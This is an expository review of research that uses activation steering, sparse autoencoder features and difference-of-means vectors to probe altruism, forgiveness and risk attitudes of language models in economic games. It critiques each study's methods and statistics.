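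The best feature of this experiment is that the vector came from a prompt about currency positions and still worked in one about dividing a pot, so it can't have merely picked up the vocabulary of dividing a pot. But the paper shows only plots of the distributions, with no table of effect sizes and no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Without randomness in the sampling, the responses were so sensitive to the vector's strength that the researchers smoothed the curves to make them legible.

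It's also unclear what the vector represents, because "rationally optimizing" doesn't mean selfish. The vector might make the model care less about the other player, or it might make the model calculate the best move instead of reciting a norm. Either change would lower the offer in the dictator game. Steering the model in the pie game could help distinguish them, because the optimal offer there is half, so a calculating model would still offer half while a greedy one might not. The paper doesn't report steering in the pie game.

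### The same method in a job search

The second task in Cook and colleagues' paper is about patience. An unemployed worker collects a benefit and receives one job offer each day. The worker can take the job and earn that wage every day from then on, or keep the benefit and see another offer the next day. The game has a small chance of ending each day.

The lowest wage a worker accepts shows their discount factor, which is how much they value tomorrow's income relative to today's. Suppose the unemployment benefit is 50 and each offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200. Ignoring the chance that the game ends, a worker turns down 100 and waits for 200 only if their discount factor is above 0.5.

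The larger models usually had a clear threshold like this. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost anything. Average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, income ten days away counts for only 11% as much as income today, which would be remarkable in a person. The estimates also varied a lot within each model, and they depended so much on the story that it is hard to call them a measure of the model's patience. Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

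The researchers built one control vector from prompts about patience and another from prompts about risk, since waiting also involves risk. Neither worked consistently. The risk vector moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's at any strength. Personas had almost no effect on any model.

Cook and colleagues suspect that the task is too complex, or that the model represents patience too diffusely for one vector to capture. A simpler possibility is that the dictator game has two familiar answers the model can switch between, giving half and giving nothing, while the job search has none. A vector that makes the model more cautious wouldn't help it work out the value of waiting.

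### An altruism direction from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, in much more detail. They adapted a method that other researchers introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy.

Sun and Zhang defined altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefiting others, often at a cost to the speaker, without expecting anything back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. The model under study answered each dilemma after five instructions encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest, for 500 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then took the difference between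 the means of the two groups of answers. They used the vector from layer 20 of 28.

None of this involves splitting money, so the six games are a real test of transfer. Three are the dictator, trust and ultimatum games. The others are a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect; a game about sharing a fishing lake; and an "apology game", in which the model has previously cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back.

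Instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge's ratings and the projection onto the vector, so the projection can indicate altruism. Steering with the vector also changed the model's choices. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 out of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Offers in the ultimatum game and repayments in the apology game rose too.

An average of $55 is surprising because a player in Fehr and Schmidt's model never gives more than half, so this direction must add more than a dislike of inequality. The instructions used to create it praise self-sacrifice, and the steered model behaves accordingly. The vector from Cook and colleagues could also be called a "generosity direction", but it has fairness at its generous end and pushes offers towards an equal split.

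A strength of 3 is also a very large change. Sun and Zhang didn't rescale their vector, so a strength of 1 already adds the entire average gap between altruistic and non-altruistic answers. At 3, the activations are probably outside their natural range. They report that coherence falls as the strength grows in either direction. At high strengths the answers become repetitive and grandiose, the reasoning sometimes contradicts the final choice, and the text occasionally switches between English and Chinese, so they concentrate on strengths between −3 and 3.

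### Is selfishness the opposite of altruism?

Sun and Zhang found that subtracting the vector hardly makes the model selfish, although it should if generosity and selfishness are two ends of one axis. Choices became slightly more self-interested down to a strength of −2, but below that the amounts offered in the dictator and ultimatum games went back up.

They suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Their other piece of evidence is that the ratings and projections looked much the same whether the model was instructed to be self-interested or given no instruction. They acknowledge that this could also be because the model is already fairly self-interested by default.

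I find the second explanation more convincing, at least for the weak effect at moderate strengths. A model that gives $15 can give $85 more but only $15 less. The "selfish" instructions are also quite mild. One recommends reciprocity and fair exchange, and another allows helping people when it requires little sacrifice. If the default activations are already near the selfish end, subtracting the vector moves them into a region that no training example came from.

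That could also explain the rise in offers at strengths below −2. When gifts are already small, errors can only push the average up. Suppose strong steering leaves 80% of the gifts at $10 and turns the rest into arbitrary amounts averaging $50. The average gift is then $18, higher than the original $15, although the model hasn't become more generous. However, *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, coherence falls sooner and more steeply when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. If altruism behaves like the traits in that study, a strength of −3 should produce fewer garbled answers than +3, which counts against this explanation.

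Results from other models are mixed. Cook and colleagues' control vector lowered offers in models that started near half and so had room to fall. Room to move doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Gemma 3's offers started at zero and rose only under extreme steering. A vector based on sparse autoencoder features in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) both raised and lowered giving, so the asymmetry isn't universal.

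A direct test would build a separate selfishness direction by contrasting selfish answers with neutral ones, then compare it with the altruism direction. If selfishness and altruism lie on a single axis, the two directions should be opposite. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, came close to this test with Llama 3 8B. Using a dictator game where the model picks one of two splits, they built directions for four motives: self-interest, competitiveness, dislike of unequal payoffs and concern for social welfare. For each motive, they estimated a coefficient that measures how strongly that motive drives the model's choices.

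Adding a single difference-of-means vector for self-interest raised that coefficient from 0.56 to 0.88, while naming the self-interested persona in the system prompt left it at 0.55. A vector can therefore steer a small model towards selfishness, and do so more effectively than a simple prompt. Selfishness may not have its own direction, though, because Wang and colleagues contrasted self-interest with its opposite, so the vector could just be an altruism vector with the sign reversed. The coefficients are also somewhat inflated, since the researchers had no separate data for evaluation.

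Their main proposal bears on the question too. They argue that no single vector is right for every input, so they grouped the activations into clusters and gave each cluster its own vector. Averaged over the four motives, this raised the coefficients by 292%, against 269% for the best method with a fixed direction. The gap is small, and for self-interest the single vector did better than the clusters. (The percentages are so large because two of the coefficients started below 0.09.)

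Evidence from a larger model is inconclusive. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B with a direction for altruism. The model played the responder in an ultimatum game, and the researchers counted accepting an offer as altruistic and rejecting it as not altruistic. But a purely selfish responder would also accept every positive offer, so directions for altruism and selfishness could produce identical results in this design.

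Training experiments also suggest that kind traits don't all go together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Training for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Retraining differs from adding a vector, but the result is a reason not to assume that every social trait falls on a single scale from nasty to nice.

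### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Steering changes how a model talks as well as what it chooses. In the dictator game, as the strength rose from −3 to +3, the word "utility" fell from 1.5 appearances per response to 0.02, while "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1. Sun and Zhang found that what a model says can change far more than how much it pays. In the apology game, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the repayment by only 50%.

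For forgiveness, the two diverged completely. The researchers used the same method to build a vector for giving second chances and restoring trust, then tested it in eight scenarios. Most of these involve another player who has behaved badly. In one, the other player has taken $15 too much, and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. In others, the model decides how much to send to someone who kept everything last time.

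Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and the game where it chooses a partner. In the trust games, at high steering strengths, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious amount, around $30. Without steering, it tended to write sympathetically about the other player's difficulties, discuss the possible gains and send more.

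The steered model's small first payment can be defended as forgiving, because it is a sensible way to restore trust, which was part of the definition of forgiveness used for the vector. Its behavior in the punishment game is harder to defend, because paying to hurt someone who wronged you is plainly unforgiving.

The result probably depends partly on how the vector was made. It came from written answers to dilemmas, in which talking about forgiveness is the same as forgiving. GPT-4.1-mini both chose which of those answers to use and rated the steered answers. If it favours warm language, the chosen answers would tend to produce a vector for warm language, and steering with that vector would then raise the ratings. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity and suggest using human raters or other automated judges. The dollar amounts are much safer evidence because, although GPT-4.1-mini extracted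 those too, finding a number in a text requires little judgment.

They also point out that they studied one model at one size. The results of Cook and colleagues support the finding that steering can raise giving, so it doesn't rest on Qwen alone. But the failure of negative steering and the reversal on forgiveness could both be specific to a 7-billion-parameter model that gives $15 by default, and may not hold for current frontier models.

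### Expecting generosity from others

Sun and Zhang built another pair of vectors for the model's predictions of how other players will behave. They used instructions that encouraged the model to be optimistic or pessimistic about how altruistic or forgiving other people are. They also changed the games to match, so in the dictator game the model predicts how much the other player will give it instead of deciding how much to give.

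Steering with the expectation vectors moved these predictions more than steering with the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The two kinds of vector overlap, but the model seems to represent "I am generous" and "they are generous" at least partly separately.

This separation is useful to a player, since an opponent's kindness can be a reason to exploit them. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, saw this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They stopped the model's reasoning after every sentence and asked it to identify its opponent and choose its next move. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the model typically settled on the right identification 40% of the way through its reasoning, but settled on an action only near the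 end. Once it was confident that the opponent would always cooperate, it tended to defect.

If steering raises the amount a model sends in the trust game or offers in the ultimatum game, we can't tell from the choice alone whether the model became kinder or began to expect something different from the other player. In the ordinary dictator game the other player makes no choice, so the rise from $15 to $55 is better evidence of generosity than any of the changes in the strategic games.

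## What is a generosity direction made of?

A difference of means captures everything that differs between two sets of prompts. A vector that makes a model give more might contain concern for the other player, a tendency to split things in half, a pleasant mood, or just a push towards the token "50". Researchers have tried two ways of separating these components, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model trained to follow instructions. One splits the vector into features that a sparse autoencoder has learned. The other varies parts of the prompt, such as the player's gender or the wording of the game, and estimates how much each contributes to the decision.

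### Changing one word

The October 2026 revision of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* takes the first approach. It starts from two system prompts that differ in only one word, which rules out differences in length and topic. One begins "You are a generous decision maker", and the other has "selfish" in place of "generous". In both cases, the model has $100 to divide with another player and must answer with a whole number.

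The researchers run each prompt once rather than sampling answers. They take the ten most likely next tokens, drop any that aren't numbers from 0 to 100, and average the rest, weighted by probability. On this measure the model gives 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With neither word in the prompt, it gives 46.4%.

"Generous" adds 2.7 points to the default and "selfish" subtracts 24.3, so almost all of the contrast is on the selfish side. The direction therefore runs from an equal split to a stingier one. By contrast, the Qwen model that Sun and Zhang steered gave little by default.

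A model that puts 44% of its probability on "50" and the rest on "0" gives $22 on average, so an average of 22.1% also doesn't necessarily mean that the model tends to give $22.

### From 8.4 million features to 2,048

The autoencoders come from OpenSAE, an open-source toolkit. They have 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, which makes 262,144 per layer and about 8.4 million across the 32 layers. Each autoencoder approximates an activation as

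h ≈ Σ f_i·d_i + b

where d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, f_i is how active the feature is (never below zero), and b is a constant vector.

To find the relevant features, the researchers take the activations at the last token of the two prompts and subtract them, layer by layer:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

Each feature then gets an attribution score, which is the projection of that difference onto the feature's direction:

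A_i = δ·d_i

A positive score means the feature's direction points from selfish towards generous, and a large score, positive or negative, means it lines up with much of the difference between the two.

A feature can score high without having changed, because there are far more features than dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction (0.8, 0.6). If only feature 1 changes, rising by 5, then δ = (5, 0). Feature 1 scores 5, and the unchanged feature 2 scores 4.

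The researchers then screen the features on eight variations of the prompt pair. Three change the sum of money to $20, $70 or $128. Three use "prosocial" or "egoistic" for one or both of the adjectives. The last two reword the task, for example by asking the model to "allocate" the money instead of dividing it. The researchers keep a feature if it is active in at least one prompt of every pair and its score always has the same sign. If the signs were random, a feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching its original sign on all eight variations, so the screen should remove a lot of noise. It can't remove features that are specific to dictator games or to numerical answers, because every variation is a dictator game with a numerical answer.

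Finally, the researchers rank the remaining features by the average size of their scores and keep the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features. Most of these are in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

### "System 1" and "System 2" features

Two thousand features are too many to interpret one by one, so the researchers sort them using the psychological terms "System 1" (fast, intuitive thinking) and "System 2" (slow deliberation). They record which features are active on 180 questions, 30 from each of six standard benchmarks, but don't measure speed or deliberation in the model.

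Three of the benchmarks represent System 1: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentences about stereotypes; and SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The System 2 benchmarks are GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and counting puzzles; and StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. If a feature is active on S1 of the first 90 questions and S2 of the other 90, its score is

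D = (S2 − S1) / (S2 + S1)

A feature active on 40 reasoning questions and 10 of the others has a D score of (40 − 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.6. The top third of the ranking (328 features) is labeled "System 2" and the bottom third (327 features) "System 1". These counts imply that only about 980 of the 2,048 candidates were ranked. The rest were probably inactive on every question, which would leave D undefined (0/0).

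The researchers say the labels summarise activity on benchmarks and don't imply human-like thought processes. The labels also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. One of the three System 1 benchmarks is a sentiment test, so a feature for "happy" or "sad" will very likely be labelled System 1. The System 2 benchmarks contain a lot of arithmetic and counting, so a feature for "half" or "zero" will probably be labelled System 2. "Emotional" and "numerical" might describe the two groups just as well as "intuitive" and "deliberative". The labels are also relative, because a third of the ranked features would be labelled System 1 even if all of them were more active on reasoning questions.

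A second classification uses the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature makes more likely. The researchers compared each feature's top ten tokens with their own list of keywords. Features that match a word such as "zero" or "minimal" count as self-interested, and those that match "split" or "equal" count as fairness features. Of these "strategy" features, 67.4% are self-interested and 32.6% are fairness features. Other keywords identify "sentiment" features, 89.9% of which are negative. Most fairness features fall in the System 2 group, while self-interested features appear in both groups.

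Some of the keyword matches are loose. One "self-interested" feature promotes "bottom", "worse" and "worst", and one "fairness" feature promotes "middle", "central" and the Czech word for "middle". A feature in layer 30 that promotes "0" and "zero" also counts as self-interested, but that layer is so close to the output that the feature may simply be producing the answer "0". The two-to-one ratio of self-interest to fairness features therefore depends partly on the keyword list.

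### Which features move the money

Activation patching shows which of the features affect the gift. While the model processes the generous prompt, the researchers set chosen features to the values they had under the selfish prompt and measure how far the gift falls. They also do the reverse.

Under the generous prompt, patching the 328 System 2 features lowers giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the System 1 features lowers it by 1.0 points, and patching a random set of unclassified candidates of the same size lowers it by 0.6. The reverse experiment gives a similar pattern in the opposite direction. Giving differs by 27.0 points between the two prompts, so the System 2 features alone account for about 38% of the gap.

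Patching all 655 classified features has nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048, so most of the candidates contribute very little. Patching the strategy features changes the gift substantially, while patching the sentiment features barely changes it. In this model, then, the generosity vector doesn't seem to work by making the model cheerful or gloomy, as a vector built from generous and selfish prompts easily could have.

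The comparison between System 1 and System 2 is harder to interpret. System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 20, and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26, closer to the output. The random set is the same size as the System 2 set, but the paper doesn't describe matching the two by layer or by how much the features' activity differs between the prompts. A feature that promotes "split" or "zero" a few layers before the answer would probably have a large effect even if it had nothing to do with deliberation.

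The researchers suggest that fairness may be tied less to the model's default responses than to deliberative processing, and they compare this with theories that people need self-control to be generous. The model's behaviour doesn't fit this well, because Llama gives 46.4% with no persona. A nearly equal split is therefore its default, and it moves away from that only when given the word "selfish".

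### The combined vector in other games

Patching needs a contrasting prompt to copy from. To steer the model without one, the researchers combine the 655 classified features into a vector at each layer:

f = α·Σ Δf_i·d_i

where Δf_i is the feature's activity under the generous prompt minus its activity under the selfish one. If the sum included every feature, it would reproduce δ, apart from the autoencoder's error. The vector is thus an ordinary difference vector with most of its parts removed, and steering with the whole of δ would be the natural way to test whether removing them helps.

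On the neutral prompt, positive values of α steadily move the gift towards an equal split and negative values steadily move it towards zero, over the range from −3 to 3. Even an α of 1 can push a feature well past its value under the generous prompt, because it adds the whole gap between the two prompts to a model that already starts near the generous end.

The researchers then applied the same vector to other games, at strengths of 1 and −1. In the trust game, the model invested an average of 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Proposers' offers in the ultimatum game and contributions to a public good also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

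These results show that the vector affects more than one game, but not all of them look like generosity. In the ultimatum game, the researchers also had the model play the responder and state the lowest offer it would accept. Positive steering raised that minimum. Someone who cares more about the proposer's payoff should accept less, so the change looks more like insisting on equal shares.

A preference for equal shares doesn't explain the trust game result, though. Because the transfer is tripled, an investor who wanted equal payoffs and expected nothing back would send 25 of 100 units, leaving both players with 75. The steered model sends 43.2 on average, which leaves it with 56.8 and gives the trustee 129.6. This could reflect an expectation that the trustee will return a good part of that, or more weight on the trustee's payoff than on equality. The steering might also just move the model's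 answers towards "half", regardless of the resulting payoffs.

Another test could help distinguish these. The researchers changed the dictator game so that each dollar the model gives up is worth either $4 or $0.25 to the recipient. Equal payoffs require giving up $20 in the first case and $80 in the second. A direction for equal payoffs should move the model's choices towards those amounts, whereas a direction for "half" should move both towards $50. In the paper's text, the researchers report only that positive steering increased the allocations.

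As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model on three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which people often get wrong by answering too quickly. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector doesn't shift every number the model writes. But each puzzle has a single correct answer, and if the model gives one number a very high probability, moderate steering won't change its answer. A better placebo would be a question with many reasonable answers between 0 and 100 that involves no other person, such as how to divide $100 between two of one's own bank accounts.

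The researchers' last two tasks come close to this. In the risk task, the model divides $100 between cash and an asset that is equally likely to pay double or nothing. In the time task, it divides $100 between today and an investment that pays 10% more in a year. The researchers tried the generosity vector on both because people's social preferences correlate with their attitudes to risk and delay. The paper plots the resulting distributions but doesn't discuss the direction or size of the shifts. If positive steering moved both allocations towards half, it would suggest that the vector contains a general preference for even splits. Otherwise, the effects might come from a real connection between the preferences. The plots alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

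### Directions for the things an experimenter varies

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) defines in advance what each component direction means by matching it to something he changes in the prompt.

In Ma's dictator game, each player has $20 and the dictator has another $20 to share, so giving $10 leaves both with $30. The prompt assigns the model a gender and an age from 20 to 60, and states whether the dictator will meet the recipient afterwards. In the "give" version the dictator can only give money, while in the "take" version they can also take up to $20 from the recipient. Ma ran 1,000 trials with random combinations of these variables and kept the 571 in which the model correctly calculated the final amounts. The model gave nothing in 200 of those and exactly half in the other 371.

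The direction for a variable X, written v_X, is a difference of means at each layer. For gender, it is the average activation over female players minus the average over male players. Because the other variables are random, their effects should roughly cancel.

They may not cancel completely, and the model may also represent two variables along overlapping directions. For example, it might represent women in these prompts as younger. Ma therefore makes each direction orthogonal, meaning perpendicular, to the others by subtracting the overlap. For two variables,

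v₁|₂ = v₁ − [(v₁·v₂)/|v₂|²]·v₂

The fraction is the multiple of v₂ that v₁ contains. He then constructs a decision direction, v_D, from the trials in which the model gave $10 minus those in which it gave nothing, and projects each variable's direction onto it:

p_X = [(v_X|others·v_D)/|v_D|²]·v_D

If p_X points the same way as v_D, the variable pushes towards giving, and its length indicates how hard.

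An invented example in two dimensions shows how much the subtraction can matter. Let the gender direction be (3, 1), the age direction (1, 1) and the decision direction (0, 2). The dot product of gender and age is 3 + 1 = 4, and the squared length of age is 2, so gender contains 4/2 = 2 copies of age. Subtracting them leaves (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the age direction.

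The original gender direction has a projection of (0, 1) on the decision direction, so being female seems to push towards giving. After the subtraction, the projection is (0, −1), so being female seems to push against giving. Neither result is a mistake, because the first includes whatever gender shares with age, and the second assigns all of the shared part to age.

Removing gender from age instead leaves (−0.2, 0.6), which is orthogonal to the original gender direction but not to the new one, (1, −1). So making each direction orthogonal to the other original directions doesn't make the new directions orthogonal to each other. To make them all orthogonal, a researcher has to remove the overlaps one after another, and the variable that comes first keeps everything it shares with the rest.

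### How each variable lines up with the decision

Ma compares the directions in two ways. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions and runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The dot product also depends on their lengths. These are the behavioural effects alongside the cosine similarities:

| Variable | Effect on the odds of giving | Cosine similarity with the decision direction |
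|---|---|---|
| "Give" version instead of "take" | × 2.88 | Close to 1 at every layer |
| Will meet the recipient | × 2.26 | Low in early layers, rising later |
| Female player | × 1.23, not significant | Between 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Age, per year | × 1.00, not significant | High in the first two layers, then low |

The first column contains odds ratios, so 2.88 does not mean "2.88 times more likely". About 65% of valid trials ended in a gift. If the "give" and "take" versions were equally common among valid trials, an odds ratio of 2.88 means that the model gave something in roughly 77% of "give" trials and 53% of "take" trials.

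The dot products grow from layer to layer, and the framing of the game has the largest, even after orthogonalisation. Gender has a moderate cosine similarity but a tiny dot product. The model clearly represents the player's gender, partly along the decision direction, but the difference between genders along that direction is too small to affect the choice much. This agrees with the regression, which found no significant effect of gender. Ma is right to report both measures, because cosine similarity alone would have made gender look important.

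He interprets the framing's cosine similarity of nearly 1 as a sign that it strongly influences the decision. But much of this similarity could come from how he builds the decision direction. He randomises the framing, but he can't randomise the model's decision because it is an outcome. With the percentages above, about 59% of the trials that ended in a gift used the "give" version, compared with 33% of the trials that ended in nothing. Subtracting one group from the other leaves about a quarter of the framing direction inside the decision direction. The two versions also differ in their instructions, so the framing direction is probably long, and a quarter of it could make up much of the decision direction. Computing the decision direction separately within each version and then averaging would remove this problem.

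### What injecting "gender" does

To change the effect of gender, Ma steered the model with gender's projection, adding α·p_gender to the activations. He tried 61 values of α, up to 30 in magnitude, at each of 31 layers. For each of these 1,891 combinations, he ran 1,000 new trials and re-estimated the effect of gender on giving. The effect was significant in 320 cases (17%) and positive in 315 of those. The coefficients in those 315 cases ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, compared with 0.21 in the original trials. Ma concludes that manipulating the vectors can substantially change how a variable relates to the decision.

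There are good reasons to doubt this. By construction, p_gender is a multiple of the decision direction, and so are the projections for age, framing and meeting the recipient, so injecting "age" with a suitable α would be the same intervention as injecting "gender". The intervention also adds the same vector whether the player is male or female, so to a first approximation it should change giving equally for both and leave the gap between them unchanged. Ma expected a larger α to produce a larger gender coefficient but found almost no correlation, below 0.05 in absolute value. His own linear approximation of the model predicts that result.

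Chance can explain the significant cases. The original coefficient was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the injections changed nothing and the true coefficient was 0.211, about 20% of new batches of this size would give a significant coefficient, nearly always a positive one. In the study, 17% did, and 98% of those coefficients were positive.

The number of valid trials is also consistent with injections that do very little. It averaged 615 per 1,000 across the 1,891 batches, with a standard deviation of 15.3. Ma attributes the rise from the original 571 to a nudge that helps the model decide more clearly. But if the model had a fixed 61.5% chance of giving a valid answer, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 15.4, which accounts for all the variation between batches without any effect of layer or strength. The original 571 may just have been low by chance. If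 the 61 values of α include zero, 31 of the batches had no intervention, and comparing them with the rest would show whether the injections caused the rise.

The test of independence has a related weakness. In 284 of the 320 significant cases, the injection didn't significantly change the coefficients of the other variables. Ma takes this as evidence that researchers can steer one variable without disturbing the others, but an injection with almost no effect would also pass this test.

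### Two ways of naming the parts

We know what "female player" means in Ma's experiment because he put those words in the prompt. But his method can only find variables he chose to vary, and the part of the decision direction it assigns to each one depends on what he subtracts first. He also chose the two ends of the decision direction, giving half and giving nothing.

The sparse autoencoder can reveal components that nobody thought to vary, but it doesn't label the features it finds. The labels in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* depend on six benchmarks and a list of keywords. The finding that these features are "deliberative" therefore depends on how they were labeled, although a few hundred of them carry most of the patching effect whatever they are called.

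The results of both studies also fit a simpler description of Llama's generosity, as a switch between two familiar answers in the dictator game, giving nothing and giving half. All 571 valid answers in Ma's original trials were one of these two, and the features that change the gift in the other study include ones that promote "zero" and "split". A test without numbers could check this, for example by having the model choose between two written plans for helping a colleague, one of which requires it to give up more. If the same features affected that choice, they would have to represent more than which answer to give in a dictator game.

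## Is there a direction for risk attitude?

A prompt can give a gamble's exact odds and payoffs, so a choice between gambles leaves less open to interpretation than a dictator game does. A "risk direction" can still be hard to interpret, because a model that gambles more often might be less risk-averse, predict better outcomes from gambles, or just pick the option labelled "A" more often.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built a direction for risk attitude in Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google. They first mapped which gambles the model prefers.

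### Mapping the gambles a model likes

Every gamble in the map pays $0, $50 or $100. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the possible gambles form a triangle. Each corner pays one amount for sure, and the point halfway between the $0 and $100 corners is a coin flip between the two, which has the same expected value as a sure $50. A risk-averse chooser prefers the sure $50, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers the coin flip.

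To map the model's preferences, Zhu and colleagues showed it two gambles and asked it to pick one. They kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a new one drawn at random from the triangle, shuffled the order and asked again. They repeated this for 3,000 choices, and each prompt contained only the current pair. The procedure comes from *Non-parametric estimation of the individual's utility map* (Noguchi, Sanborn and Stewart, 2013), which developed it for people.

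The gambles that the chain keeps form a sample of the model's preferences. To see why, suppose each gamble z has a positive score π(z), and the model picks a new gamble z' over the current one with probability

A(z', z) = π(z') / (π(z') + π(z))

This is the Barker acceptance rule, which comes from physics simulations. Now suppose the chain already holds each gamble in proportion to its score. It then moves from z to z' at a rate proportional to

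π(z)·A(z', z) = π(z)·π(z') / (π(z') + π(z))

Swapping z and z' leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions don't change. In the long run, the share of steps the chain is at each gamble is therefore proportional to π. For example, with only two gambles, X and Y, if the model picked X over Y 75% of the time, the chain would be at X for 75% of steps.

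The rule is the formula Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios, π(z) = exp(u(z)/τ). It assumes that one score per gamble explains all the choices. The model's choices must also be somewhat random, because if it always picked the better gamble, they would move towards the sure $100 and then hardly change. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1. The resulting map didn't resemble the predictions of either expected utility theory or prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people gamble.

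### From the map to a vector

Next, the researchers showed Gemma one gamble at a time, asked for a single word on how much it appealed, and recorded the activations h. They used lasso regression to predict each gamble's density in the map from those activations. Up to scaling, lasso chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ_i (π_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ·Σ_j |w_j|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when an activation has thousands of entries. Here λ was 10. Scaling the weights to length 1 gave a separate steering vector for each layer.

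They compared this vector with two others. One used the same regression but replaced the density with a certainty equivalent, which was Gemma's answer when asked the most it would pay to play the gamble if it started with $100. The other was the difference between the average activations for 20 risk words, such as "danger", "gamble" and "loss", and 19 safety words, such as "shelter", "guarantee" and "gain".

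The regression's vector should represent something like "this gamble is appealing" rather than an attitude to risk. The density measures the model's preference for a gamble, and everyone prefers a sure $100 to a sure $0, whatever their attitude to risk. The data also come from one model with one attitude, so they contain no variation in attitude. The vector may still be useful for steering, but a direction for risk attitude would have to distinguish a cautious chooser from a bold one facing the same gamble.

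### Steering four classic choices

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices from research on the fourfold pattern, a regularity in how people treat risk:

| Choice | Expected value of the gamble | What people tend to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000, or a sure gain of $3,000 | $3,200 | Sure gain |
| 5% chance of winning $100, or a sure gain of $5 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a sure loss of $3,000 | −$3,200 | Gamble |
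| 5% chance of losing $100, or a sure loss of $5 | −$5 | Sure loss |

People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and the pattern reverses for losses. According to prospect theory, this is partly because people give small probabilities too much weight, which would also explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

Language models' choices only partly match this human pattern. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that versions of prospect theory best fit the choices of eight out of nine models. But the models weighted losses only 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in the classic estimate for people.

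A single direction for risk tolerance should make the gamble more likely in all four rows. The researchers added each vector at every token position, with multipliers from −900 to +900, and measured

steerability = average over the four choices of (p₊ − p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of gambling at +900 and −900. A value of 1 means that steering switches the model from never gambling to always gambling. The two regression vectors shifted choices in the intended direction, and the word-list vector had little effect. The best layers were 39 for both regression vectors and 41 for the word lists, close to the end of Gemma's 42 layers.

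The evidence for the regression vectors is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the best layer using the same four choices they used to test the vectors, and they didn't test random vectors for comparison. In their example prompt, the gamble is option A. They shuffled the order of the options when building the map but don't mention shuffling it for this test, so a vector that simply makes the model more likely to answer "A" might produce the same result. In two of the four choices, the options have equal expected values, and Buchanan and Foster found that position matters most when options are nearly tied.

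The replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B adds to this concern. That model chose the gamble with 100% probability in all four cases, and no vector changed this. A model that always answers "A" would produce the same results. For the larger model, the weak effect of the word-list vector is some reassurance, since that vector had the same length and the researchers also tested it at its best layer.

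### Everyday risks and written opinions

The researchers also asked Gemma to rate 150 everyday risks from 1 to 7. These included bungee jumping, betting on horses, heavy drinking and passing off someone else's work as one's own. The vector from the chain of gambles moved the ratings the most of the three. Its best layer was now 8, compared with 28 for the vector from the certainty equivalents and 2 for the one from the word lists.

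Zhu and colleagues compare this with human psychology, in which perception comes before decision. The comparison is loose, because each layer has its own vector, and the layer at which a vector works best depends on the vector as well as on what the layer does. At layer 1, the vectors from the chain and from the certainty equivalents point in roughly opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.63, which rises to 0.64 by layer 41.

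The steering vector that worked best on gambles came from layer 39, and the one that worked best on ratings came from layer 8. The same method therefore worked on both tasks, but these results don't show that a single unchanged direction transfers from one to the other.

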